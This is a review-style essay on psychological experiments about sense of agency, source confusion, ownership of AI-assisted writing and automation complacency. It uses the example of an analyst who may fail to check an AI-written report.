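Many psychologists doubt that binding measures agency. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, Buehner (2012) found that mechanical causes also produce binding, and concluded that it comes from perceiving one event as the cause of another. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events. People judged the interval before the effect to be no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one, but shorter after either than after an external event. On this account, binding results from combining information from the senses and predicting when an effect will occur.

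Others still think intention matters. In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues found as much binding when people watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that a tendency to give middling answers had hidden a difference, so they grouped intervals of the same length to reduce it. The real intervals averaged 467 milliseconds. Their 26 participants gave average estimates of 271 milliseconds after pressing the button, 335 after watching the virtual hand press it and 308 when the button moved by itself. Two further attempts to reproduce the 2019 result, one of them a direct replication, also failed.

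Measurement is another problem. Cao argues in *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* that shifts in where people direct their attention can distort their reports of when events happened. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) compared two online methods in *Method matters*. Some participants estimated an interval in milliseconds and others reproduced it by pressing a key twice. The two methods gave different, often opposite, patterns, which is a reason for caution about the online estimates in the ghost game. Binding also appears unsuitable for assessing individuals. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another showed a shift opposite to the one expected, for either the action or its outcome.

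When people work with a machine, their reported agency can also differ without a significant difference in binding. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) had students use motorised arms to guide a cursor to one of two virtual buttons. They did this alone, jointly with another student, or with a computer that picked a button at random and pulled their hand towards it. Pressing the button produced a tone after a short delay. At the end, the students rated their agency from −3 to 3. The average rating was 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another person and −2.24 with the computer, but average time estimates did not differ significantly. Participants knew that the computer had chosen the button, yet the tone followed the press equally predictably in all three conditions.

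Within the human pairs, students who reported more agency did show stronger binding, and they tended to lead the movement. Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the effects of a movement. That would explain why binding sometimes accompanies agency, since people can usually predict what they control.

This dispute limits what binding can show about the analyst. She might perceive a short interval between sending a request and receiving an answer only because she has learned how long the AI usually takes. The evidence that automation weakens the sense of agency is stronger, because participants in the flight simulator reported feeling less agency as well as giving longer estimates of the interval. But neither binding nor a rating of agency measures whether someone experiences a system as part of herself.

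### From hand tools to AI systems

Tool embodiment seems to depend on immediate, predictable feedback. The macaques saw the rake move as they moved their hands, and the rubber hand illusion weakened when sight and touch were out of sync. Timing also affects the sense of agency. Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, cites his earlier finding that people feel less strongly that they caused a sound when it follows their movement after a delay. A chatbot may take several seconds to answer and may answer the same request differently the next time. An AI agent may work for hours unattended. Using either therefore seems unlikely to produce the bodily changes seen with rakes and grabbers.

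People can feel responsible for events they did not produce. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman in which an experimenter stood behind a participant wearing a smock and put his own arms through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, especially when they heard an instruction for each movement beforehand. A prompt also describes what is about to happen, so users might feel that they partly produced an answer that matches it. But people are more likely to infer that they caused something when no other cause is obvious, and chatbot users can see that the AI wrote the answer.

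An AI's influence is harder to notice when it affects a choice. Toida discusses forcing, in which a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels the choice was free. He argues that research on binding cannot explain this, because that research concerns the relation between an action and its outcome, not why a choice feels like one's own. Kong makes the related point that generative AI can influence a decision before the person acts. If an AI lists a company's currency risk first among five risks, the analyst might make that risk the focus of her report and regard the choice as entirely hers. Forcing shows that such a mistake is possible, but magicians design their techniques to produce it, so their success does not indicate how often AI users make it.

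These experiments also give reason to distinguish between no longer attending to a tool and failing to notice that its output is wrong. Skill makes the first more likely but can make the second less likely, because practised users have precise expectations. Typists slowed down after their own wrong keystrokes even when the screen showed the right word. An experienced AI user might similarly notice at once that a system has ignored an instruction or changed its usual format, but a wrong figure in the usual format would violate neither expectation. To test whether embodiment affects vigilance, experimenters would need to both interrupt the tool and introduce errors into its output, then compare how quickly people detect each.

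Autocomplete is a better candidate for tool embodiment than a chatbot because suggestions appear within moments as the user types, and she can accept one with a single key. But a typist can detect her own wrong keystrokes without looking at the screen, and she loses this safeguard when she accepts a suggestion. She presses the accept key correctly whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so she can find an error only by reading the suggestion.

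## Experiments on judging one's own work and other people's

A typist who accepts an autocomplete suggestion may later reread the sentence as if she had written it. If people check work less carefully when they believe it is their own, she will be less likely to catch an error in it. Psychologists have tested whether people do this by misleading them about who produced an argument, an estimate or a theory. Most of these experiments did not involve AI, and they don't test whether using an AI leads people to believe its work is their own.

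### Arguments returned under another name

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with one unstated premise. For example, participants might be told that a shop sells chairs and that none of them are wooden, then asked what follows about the shop's furniture. The unstated premise is that chairs are furniture. The valid answer is that some of the furniture is not wooden, and a tempting wrong answer is that none of the furniture is wooden. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and explained their choice.

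Participants then saw all five problems again. The screen showed their own earlier answer along with an answer and explanation from "another participant", and they could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers swapped the two answers. Someone who had answered that none of the furniture was wooden would read that she had said some of it was not wooden, and that another participant had said none of it was. The other participant's explanation was the one she had written herself. The researchers told people who had answered wrongly that they had given the valid answer, and people who had answered correctly that they had given the most common wrong one.

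At the end, the researchers described the swap and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Fifty-three percent said they had, but only about a third of those could identify the affected problem. Among those who said they had not noticed, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer the researchers had attributed to them.

Participants who took their own arguments for a stranger's rejected 66% of those for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones. General hostility to strangers' arguments would have led them to reject both kinds at the same rate. The share of these participants with a valid answer rose from 41% to 62%.

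In a second experiment, which added a step, 174 participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer, and then saw the swapped version. Of these participants, 46% said they had noticed the swap, and the others rejected 58% of their own arguments. The table shows how the others treated their answers at each stage. A hit means rejecting an invalid answer, and a false alarm means rejecting a valid one.

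| What participants were judging | Invalid answers rejected | Valid answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own quick answer, while arguing for it | 20% | 24% | −0.14 | 0.77 |
| Their own argument, presented as a stranger's | 69% | 43% | 0.68 | −0.17 |

While arguing for their own answers, participants seldom changed them and were no more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. When they thought a stranger had written the argument, they objected more often and were better at telling valid answers from invalid ones.

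### What else the swap changed

The two stages differed in how participants could object, as well as in the supposed author. Participants had to change a quick answer to reject it, but after the swap they could reject their own argument just by keeping the answer on the screen. People who dislike changing answers would therefore seem reluctant to object at the first stage and ready to object at the second, whoever they thought had written the argument.

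That would not explain why participants also became better at telling valid answers from invalid ones. But the swap also showed them a rival answer, which was valid whenever their own was invalid, and a wrong answer is easier to spot beside the right one. Participants also improved on the four problems that the researchers did not alter, where they knew which answer was theirs and read a rival answer with an argument for it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing a competing answer rather than from forgetting whose argument it is.

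Trouche and colleagues emphasise agreement more than authorship. They point out that people also examine other people's arguments superficially when they agree with the conclusion. Since people normally agree with the arguments they make, authorship and agreement usually go together, and the swap reversed both at once. Suppose the analyst already believes the company can pay its debts, and the AI's draft reaches the same conclusion. On this account, she would read the draft leniently even if every page were labelled as AI-written.

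The rejection rates also cover only the people who missed the swap. Participants who had answered correctly noticed it more often than those who had answered incorrectly (64% versus 41% in the first experiment, and 61% versus 30% in the second). The remaining participants were therefore worse at the problems than the full group, and may have been less attentive.

Some of Trouche and his colleagues' participants may also have noticed the swap without admitting it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked people to choose between photographs, sometimes showed them the photograph they had not chosen, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants' pupils widened more after a swap whether or not they mentioned it, and some later reported having noticed swaps that they had let pass. Trouche and his colleagues partly guarded against this by asking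 about the swap outright. In their second experiment, they also assured half the participants that they would be paid whatever they said, which made no significant difference to how many reported the swap. If some participants secretly recognised their own argument, the effect on the rejection rate is hard to predict. They might have returned to that argument, or gone along with the answer on the screen to avoid a fuss.

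### Estimates and theories labelled as one's own

The same four researchers later ran a test that depends less on reasoning. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their estimates beside another participant's and could revise it. On ordinary questions, they moved about a fifth of the way towards the other estimate, a weight of advice of about 0.2. Weighting both estimates equally would give 0.5.

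On one or two questions, the researchers presented the participant's real estimate as the stranger's and told her she had given a different number. Participants gave their real estimate an average weight of 0.39 when the false number was arbitrary, and 0.26 in another experiment, where the researchers swapped their answers for two countries. If people favoured their own estimates because they remembered good reasons for them, they should have moved most of the way back to the real one. In the second experiment, someone who had guessed 82 years for Japan and 66 for Russia would read that she had guessed 66 for Japan and that someone else had guessed 82. At the average weight of 0.26, she would settle on about 70, which is 12 years below what she had said a few minutes before.

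These results cover only the participants who said they had not noticed the change, who made up between 68% and 84% of participants across the four experiments. Asking people to answer quickly did not weaken their preference for the attributed number, which suggests that they were not simply thinking up reasons to defend it.

These experiments come closer to isolating the belief "this is mine", because participants had no real history with the number they favoured, at least for that country. But the number attributed to them was also the starting point on the screen, and people might have stayed near any starting point. The researchers also measured how far people moved from that number, not whether they looked for errors. Someone who gives her own estimate too much weight may still check it carefully if she is given an almanac.

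Trouche and colleagues attribute the result to wariness of other people, whose interests may differ from one's own. On this view, people discount what others tell them unless they have a reason to trust it, rather than especially admiring their own opinions. If the analyst took an AI's figure for her own, she would not discount it in this way. In an earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries, described in the same article, people combined forecasts from four advisers. The experimenters varied whether one forecast was really the participant's own and whether they said it was. Participants gave somebody else's forecast as much weight as their own if the experimenters told them it was theirs. They gave the forecast less weight only when it came from someone else and the experimenters said so.

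Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017), in *The SPOT Effect*, found signs of both favouritism towards oneself and wariness of others. Participants considered a theory about which of two imaginary alien species preyed on the other. According to Jarrett (2017), in *Psychologists uncover a new self-serving bias*, the researchers told some people to imagine that the theory was their own and others that it belonged to someone called Alex. Participants then read seven facts, one at a time, and rated how likely the theory was to be true after each. Early facts mildly supported it, for example that the supposed predators were bigger. Later facts counted strongly against it, for example that the supposed prey had been seen eating dead predators.

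People rated the theory as more likely to be true when it was "theirs" than when it was Alex's or no one's, so distrust of Alex cannot be the whole explanation. The bias was no stronger in people who scored higher on other measures of self-flattery. It was also small, at 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations according to Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016). If ratings follow a normal curve, a typical person judging her own theory would rate it higher than about 59% to 63% of the comparison group did, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

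The instructions may explain part of even this small effect. Someone who imagines having a theory may also imagine believing it and rate it accordingly, whereas someone rating Alex's theory isn't prompted to believe it. Everyone also read the same seven facts, so the experiment tested how people interpret evidence they are given, but the analyst's mistake was failing to look at the accounts at all.

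These experiments are a poor test of Pierce and his co-authors' prediction that people take more care of what they own. Participants in the logic and life-expectancy experiments received a fixed payment of less than a dollar, and nobody suffered if the alien theory was wrong, so participants had much less reason to be careful than the analyst has. People can also be both careful and lenient. The analyst might open every source because her reputation is at stake, then accept a weak explanation for a discrepancy because the conclusion is hers.

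### Proofreading and familiarity

Writers often find it hard to see mistakes in their own work. This could be because ownership lowers scrutiny, or because they know the text unusually well. A writer may read what she expects to find instead of what is on the page, and she could do the same with a stranger's text that she had nearly memorised.

Proofreading experiments have tried to separate the effect of having written a text from the effect of being familiar with it. In one experiment, students wrote an essay about student life for 30 minutes. Twenty minutes later, they looked for planted errors, such as "student like" for "student life". They caught fewer in their own essays than in other students' essays that they had not seen before. But students who had first studied an error-free copy of someone else's essay caught more errors in it than students who had not seen it. After a further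 experiment with two weeks between writing and proofreading, the researchers concluded that writers probably did worse because they were extremely familiar with the text, not because they had written it.

Not all studies have found this disadvantage. In one, a computer program replaced small words in people's own passages and in passages by others. The results favoured the opposite prediction, that knowing a text well makes errors introduced by someone else easier to notice. Substantial changes to the typescript seemed to weaken this advantage. In two more recent eye-tracking experiments, people were not significantly worse at proofreading their own writing, even after studying it until it was overfamiliar.

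The difference may depend partly on who introduced the error. If the analyst writes a paragraph and asks an AI to polish it, she knows what it should say, so she might notice a missing "not", much as those writers noticed the program's changes. If the AI wrote the paragraph, she has no correct version in memory to compare it with. The students who benefited from a preview had studied an error-free copy, but the draft the analyst first read already contained the wrong interest figure, 4.1 million, which became more familiar each time she reread it.

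People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This may explain a difference between the life-expectancy experiments. Participants gave their real estimate a weight of 0.39 when they had seen only that number before, and 0.26 when they had seen both numbers before. Repetition seems to have drawn people towards their real estimate, but the number labelled as theirs still had more influence in both cases.

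The right remedy depends on whether the analyst misses errors because the text is familiar or because she regards it as her own. A two-week break might make the text less familiar, but she would still know that the report was hers. Giving the AI's paragraphs a different colour might stop her regarding them as her own without making them less familiar. Assigning a separate reviewer removes both ownership and familiarity, so if the reviewer catches more errors, that alone does not show which of the two caused the analyst to miss them.

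### Code labelled as AI-generated

Programmers regularly review other people's code, so code review is a useful setting for testing whether labelling work as AI-generated changes how people check it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to 10 minutes for each. People had written the underlying code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was available. In two of the files, a header attributed one or two passages to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw the same passages with the header and others saw them without it, so differences in the code could not explain differences in how people read it.

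Participants looked longer at code that carried the label. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (33%) on a six-line passage with nested conditions, but made little difference on the shortest and simplest passages. Participants' eye jumps between resting points stayed about the same length. Since shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading, Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

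That conclusion depends on jump length being a good measure of thoroughness. A reviewer could read in the same pattern but think harder at each stop, and the extra time might help her find errors. Khojah and her co-authors cite an experiment by Chandrika and colleagues in which the time reviewers spent looking at faulty code correlated with the number of faults they found. Khojah's team also planted faults in its own files, to make the task realistic, but did not assess whether participants detected them. The extra 15 seconds might therefore have led to more errors caught, more false alarms or neither.

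The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers said they used it. Seven of those 14 treated the prompt as a requirement and moved back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. Unlabelled passages had no prompt, so part of the extra time spent on labelled code may reflect this comparison rather than suspicion of AI. Testing a label that said only "AI-generated" would separate the two effects.

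Twenty participants said they used the same approach and criteria for labelled and unlabelled code, while the other 12 said they looked for different things. People who trusted AI more tended to focus on style and consistency, and those who trusted it less focused on logic. A label could therefore lead two equally diligent reviewers to catch different errors. Khojah and colleagues also describe earlier work. Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written the code. Tang and colleagues found that developers who knew an AI had generated the code searched more and looked back and forth between code and comments more often.

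A game developer in the CodeForgeAI experiment explained why the supposed author mattered. The developer would assume that a person probably had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but would immediately be suspicious of the same complexity from an AI. Reviewers who mistook AI-written code for their own might be even more generous, since they would assume that they had had a reason and forgotten it. The experiment cannot confirm this, because nobody reviewed code that they had written or believed they had written.

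### AI work that the reader regards as her own

These experiments cover several combinations of real and supposed authorship, but not the one that matters most for the analyst.

| Who produced the work | What the reader believed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | A stranger produced it | Whether she rejected valid and invalid arguments |
| The experimenters, or the reader for another question | The estimate was her own | How far she moved towards another estimate |
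| The experimenters | She was to imagine the theory was hers | How likely she thought it was to be true |
| Human programmers | An AI produced it | How long she looked and how far her eyes jumped |
| An AI | It is her own | Not covered by these experiments |

The nearest results suggest that an analyst who regards the AI's figure as her own would be slower to give it up when someone disagrees. If a colleague estimated the yearly interest at around 40 million, she might give that estimate too little weight. There is better evidence for this failure than for her never opening the accounts. She might also not give the figure the extra attention that readers give to work labelled as AI-generated. But the code experiment compared labelled code with unlabelled code in a colleague's submission, so it can't show how much attention she would give to work she thought was hers.

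A version of the swap could fill the gap. Participants would write some sections of a report and an AI would write the others, in a similar style and with access to the same accounts. A week later, participants would review some of the AI's sections, which would contain planted errors. The experimenters would tell some participants that they had written a section themselves, others that an AI had written it, and others that another participant had. Everyone would have read each section equally often beforehand, to keep familiarity the same. The experimenters would also have to leave out competing answers, so that the label could not change how much help people got in spotting a mistake.

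If believing "I wrote this" makes people check less, participants who believe it should open fewer of the accounts. If it makes them more lenient, they should open as many accounts as other participants but need more evidence before flagging an error, which would raise c without necessarily lowering d′. Offering half of each group a bonus for a correct final report would help show whether an incentive makes people take more care over work they believe is theirs.

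## Experiments on mistaking an AI's contribution for one's own

Trouche and his colleagues had to deceive people into treating someone else's number as their own. People who work with an AI could make the same mistake by forgetting which ideas came from it. The analyst might ask an AI which risks to cover, write about the first one it lists, currency risk, and believe a month later that covering it was her own idea. Researchers have tested how often people misremember where ideas and sentences came from, and whether using technology leads them to overrate their own abilities. Others have studied how much people feel that work is theirs when they know an AI helped produce it.

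### Source monitoring

People often have to work out where a memory came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading account of how they do it. According to this account, people consider what they remember seeing or hearing, the time and place, their feelings, and their mental effort. The analyst infers that she wrote a sentence if she remembers struggling over it, and that the AI wrote it if she remembers it appearing in a chat window. When she remembers few such details, she relies on weaker cues, such as how familiar the sentence seems or how easily it comes to mind. Source confusion occurs when people infer the wrong source.

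Even without AI, people in brainstorming groups sometimes claim other people's ideas as their own without realising it. People usually recognise what they produced more easily than what they only read or heard, but they can still confuse the two if their own contributions resemble someone else's. An AI's contributions are likely to resemble the user's because they respond to her request and she can edit them in her own document.

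### Ideas and sentences a week later

Zindulka's team preregistered their experiment, recording the plan in advance, and analysed results from 184 people in the United States and Britain. Participants gave five short ideas for each of eight practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans. They thought of the ideas themselves for half the problems and pasted them from a chatbot for the other half. They then expanded each idea into a sentence, either writing it themselves or pasting it from the chatbot. Some sentences therefore expressed the chatbot's idea in the participant's words, or the reverse.

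About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they remembered working on each. For each one they remembered, they said whether they had used AI support to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
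|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of correctly identifying an idea's source were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence than when the participant worked entirely alone. The odds were 86% lower when those roles were reversed. Accuracy fell by less, by 55 and 28 percentage points respectively, because odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the first case, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 37.7%, which took the odds from about 12 to 1 down to about 0.6 to 1. The same 95% fall in odds would reduce an accuracy of 99% only to 83%.

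Participants claimed the AI's idea as their own about 62% of the time when they had written the sentence about it. They claimed their own idea only 64% of the time when the AI had written the sentence, crediting the AI with the rest, so their answers gave almost no indication of whose idea it had been. Forcing, the magician's technique, showed that people can mistake an outside influence for their own choice, and this experiment gives an idea of how often AI users might do so. If the analyst writes up a risk that the AI suggested, she may well remember choosing it herself.

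The researchers fitted a model to estimate how often people remembered a source and what they guessed when they didn't. It estimated that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When they had to guess, they chose the AI 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences, so they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences. The researchers suggest that this is because ideas resemble people's own thoughts, whereas people associate fluent sentences with chatbots. The model did not reproduce how answers varied from one sentence to another, so these figures are only averages.

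Participants had little sense of when they were wrong about an idea's source. When they had expanded the AI's idea, they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything themselves. They were less than one point more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so the analyst could not rely on feeling sure that an idea was hers.

Some of these errors may come from the wording of the question. In the second session, participants saw only the sentence, not the original idea. One participant took the phrase "Resilient Infrastructure" from the AI and wrote about buildings, roads and utilities that could withstand floods and storms. Someone in that position might reasonably think the "underlying idea" included the details they had added. Many participants also judged by style, such as tone, grammar or American spelling. If a sentence read like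 a chatbot's, they may have assumed the idea was the chatbot's too.

The experiment also had no human partner for comparison, so it does not show that people confuse their own work with an AI's more than with a colleague's. Participants could not consult their chats, though many AI users can. But pasting the AI's words unchanged should have made the sources easier to distinguish than in a draft that a person and an AI have revised several times.

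Source confusion also does not require self-extension, since the analyst could forget where an idea came from while still regarding the AI as a separate tool. But once she has forgotten, she is in much the same position as the people Trouche and his co-authors misled. Zindulka and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that she might then trust a document too much, or lose confidence in her own expertise after discovering an AI's mistake.

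### Confusion about one's own ability

People can also know where an answer came from but misjudge how much they know themselves. Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported in 2015 that people who had searched the internet for explanations rated themselves better able to explain unrelated subjects. Ward reported in 2021 that people who used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory and thinking, and overestimated how much they would know without the internet. Ward concluded that people mistake the internet's knowledge for their own.

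That conclusion is close to self-extension, but a simpler explanation is possible. Someone who has just found a series of correct answers might feel more capable in general, without confusing Google's knowledge with her own. Her confidence would still be misplaced if it led her to skip a check, but it would come from her recent success.

*Mind or Machine?* repeated part of this research and added a comparison with digital agents, which answer requests in conversation. In the first of two experiments, using a search engine raised people's ratings of their own mental abilities, but using a digital agent did not. In the second, a more humanlike agent seemed to lower those ratings compared with a less humanlike agent or thinking alone. The researchers conclude that conversation can help people distinguish their own knowledge from outside knowledge. This fits Wheeler's suggestion that people are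 more likely to notice a device they talk to.

A conversational system can still leave people overconfident about their results. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues. In the first, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once for each. They scored about 13 on average, roughly three points higher than an earlier group without AI, but estimated their scores at about 17. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

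The second experiment randomly assigned 452 people to work with or without AI and offered a bonus for estimating their score correctly. The AI group again scored higher, and still overestimated its scores despite the bonus. Without AI, the weakest participants overestimated their scores the most. With AI, strong and weak participants overestimated by similar amounts.

These findings do not contradict *Mind or Machine?*, because users of a digital agent rated their own minds in that study, whereas Dolan describes people estimating a score they had achieved with ChatGPT's help. Someone who thought ChatGPT was nearly always right would expect a high score even if she took no credit for it. Another explanation, suggested by Fernandes and colleagues, is that a fluent answer makes people feel they understand the problem. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask participants to predict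 both the score ChatGPT would get alone and the score they would get on a similar test without it. Only an inflated prediction for the unaided test would suggest that people had mistaken the AI's ability for their own.

### Signing text without feeling that one owns it

People may put their names on AI-written work without believing that they wrote it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2022 experiment in which 30 people each produced four postcards from New York and uploaded them to a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves and changed up to 30 words of another that GPT-3, an early language model, had written. They chose the third from three AI-written versions and were given the fourth without a choice. The website had a blank field for the author's name.

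Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. They generally didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI's postcards, but they often did not name the AI as an author. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect, and they found it again in a second experiment with 96 people, which also included supposedly human ghostwriters. Participants were more likely to say that a supposedly human ghostwriter owned a text than that an AI ghostwriter did, so the gap between who they thought owned the text and whom they credited was larger for the supposedly human ghostwriters.

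This comparison makes self-extension an unlikely explanation for the missing credit. People also left off the name of a stranger who wrote a postcard for them, and they presumably don't experience that stranger as part of themselves. Social convention may have mattered more, since people normally sign postcards with their own names. A signature on an AI-written report is therefore poor evidence that the signer feels she wrote it.

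Draxler and colleagues also tested whether the ghostwriter effect changes when an AI writes in the user's style. Half the participants in the first experiment received text from a model trained on their own writing, and the others received generic text. The personalised text was slightly closer to participants' own writing, but personalisation did not affect the ghostwriter effect. Because the researchers told everyone that the AI had been personalised, the experiment did not test whether people feel more ownership when they believe that an AI has adapted to them.

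### Longer prompts and more effort

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) varied how much people contributed before the AI wrote anything. Thirty-one participants produced stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. They wrote one story alone and used prompts of different lengths for the others, then rated their psychological ownership from 1 to 7.

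| What participants wrote | Average ownership |
|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 6.29 |

Longer prompts usually contained more of the plot, and the AI's stories resembled those prompts more closely. One participant said that with a longer prompt, ChatGPT's story was "almost the same as mine". In a second experiment with 34 people, ownership did not rise further when participants had to write prompts of 200 to 250 words, which were longer than the stories. Average ownership was 4.54, compared with 6.19 for writing without AI.

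People who feel more ownership after writing a longer prompt may be right, because more of the story is theirs. In Zindulka's experiment, by contrast, participants claimed ideas that had come from the AI. Ownership ratings alone cannot show that people have mistaken an AI's contribution for their own. Researchers would also have to measure how much each party contributed and test whether people overestimate their share.

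Effort may also increase a sense of ownership without adding anything to the work. In the follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, 29 people could either write a longer prompt or do something tedious to submit a short one. One version made them hold down a button for up to a minute, and another made them move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Median ownership was 28 out of 100 with an ordinary button, 41 when they had to hold the button down and 47.5 with the slider. One participant felt "a slightly deeper connection" to the story because moving the slider felt like work.

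Participants also wrote longer prompts when submission was tedious, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of effort from that of a larger contribution. They always used the ordinary button first, and may have become more involved with practice. A second experiment with 30 new people added AI suggestions for expanding the prompt. With the delay or the slider, median prompts grew to about 150 words, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. Mental demand predicted ownership better than prompt length did.

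Designers might reduce missed errors by slowing users down so that they think about their requests, but the extra effort could also make users more attached to the result. Pierce and his co-authors would expect attached users to take more care of the work, while the experiments by Trouche and his co-authors suggest that they might be slower to admit it was wrong. Joshi and Vogel asked for fiction, which had no factual errors to find.

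### AI-written goals and code

Personal goals might seem especially likely to feel like one's own, even if an AI writes them. In *Optimized but Unowned*, 470 people wrote reflections on their past year. Half then used these to write three goals, while the others had to retype, word for word, first-person goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections. Independent raters judged the AI's goals to be more specific, more measurable and better formed in other ways.

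People who received AI-written goals felt less ownership of them, averaging 4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for people who wrote their own. They also felt less committed to their goals and less able to achieve them. Two weeks later, 47% of those who returned had acted on at least two of the AI's goals, compared with 73% of those who had written their own. Ownership of the AI's goals was almost unchanged, at 4.23, so there was no sign that people had come to see them as their own.

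Retyping the AI-written goals took effort, but people did not feel that they had written them, rating their authorship at 36 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. Typing someone else's words requires few decisions, whereas participants in the prompt experiments decided what the stories would be about. The goals experiment had no group that received the goals without retyping them, so retyping may have increased ownership a little.

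Similarly, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues found that programming students regarded less of their code as their own when they had used ChatGPT. These students scored 89% on the programming tasks, compared with 69% for students using web search. Immediately afterwards, however, 48% could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 85% of the web search group. The ChatGPT group also finished sooner, so they spent less time with the code.

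Of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Students' estimates of how much of the code was their own varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. That variation would make sense if the students who wrote code claimed most of it and the others claimed little, but the researchers did not set out to compare the two groups.

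All but two of the 29 students were also willing to credit ChatGPT, either in an acknowledgement or as an author. The other two claimed sole authorship. The students chose from a list that included several ways of crediting ChatGPT, but that alone probably doesn't explain their openness, because the ghostwriter effect also appeared in the second postcard experiment, where participants selected from options instead of filling in a blank field. The students may have been readier to give credit because they were answering a questionnaire, not publishing their work, and attitudes to disclosure could also have changed since 2022. Willingness to credit an AI still doesn't lead to disclosure when people have forgotten that it helped.

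### Which uses bring AI closer to the self

None of these experiments measured self-extension directly, so they give only indirect evidence of which uses produce it. It is most likely when people develop an AI's suggestion in their own words or think hard about what to request. People who expanded an AI's idea often later claimed it as their own, and people who planned a story in detail felt more ownership of the result. Looking things up with a search engine may also lead people to think more highly of their own minds. People tend to feel distant from a finished text they are given, even if it draws on their own lives or they retype every word. A conversational agent can also create distance, especially if it seems human.

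In the same report, the analyst might see the AI's paragraph on interest payments as someone else's work because she only pasted it in, but come to believe that the decision to focus on currency risk was hers. She would then know to check the interest figure, but might never ask whether the AI had overlooked a more serious risk.

She knows where the paragraph came from on the day she pastes it in. A year later, she might copy the figure from her old report into a new one, remembering that she wrote the report but not that she left the figure unchecked. Researchers do not yet know whether people check such material less. Fernandes's participants sometimes accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers, but the researchers did not vary whether participants regarded those answers as their own. The experiments on memory and ownership did not test whether people caught an AI's errors.

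## Experiments on whether people check AI output

Researchers were counting the machine errors that people miss long before chatbots existed. In early experiments, operators in simulated cockpits had to notice when an automated system failed while they were doing another task. Recent experiments give people an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong and record how often they adopt its answers. Few of these experiments examine whether people experience the machine as part of themselves.

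### Monitoring a reliable machine

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported two experiments in which 40 people worked at a simulated flight console for four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system failed to deal with a fault, participants had to notice and correct it themselves. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than the others did.

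In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught failures efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied. So people could recognise failures when they were looking for them, but missed them when other tasks needed their attention and they had little reason to check the system.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains this by how people divide their attention. Steering goes wrong within seconds if the operator neglects it, while the automated task usually runs well without her, so she gradually shifts her attention to the steering. If the automated system often gets worse, she keeps returning some attention to it. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. Similarly, in automation bias, a person who follows a wrong recommendation may never have looked at the evidence against it, or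 may have looked without taking it in.

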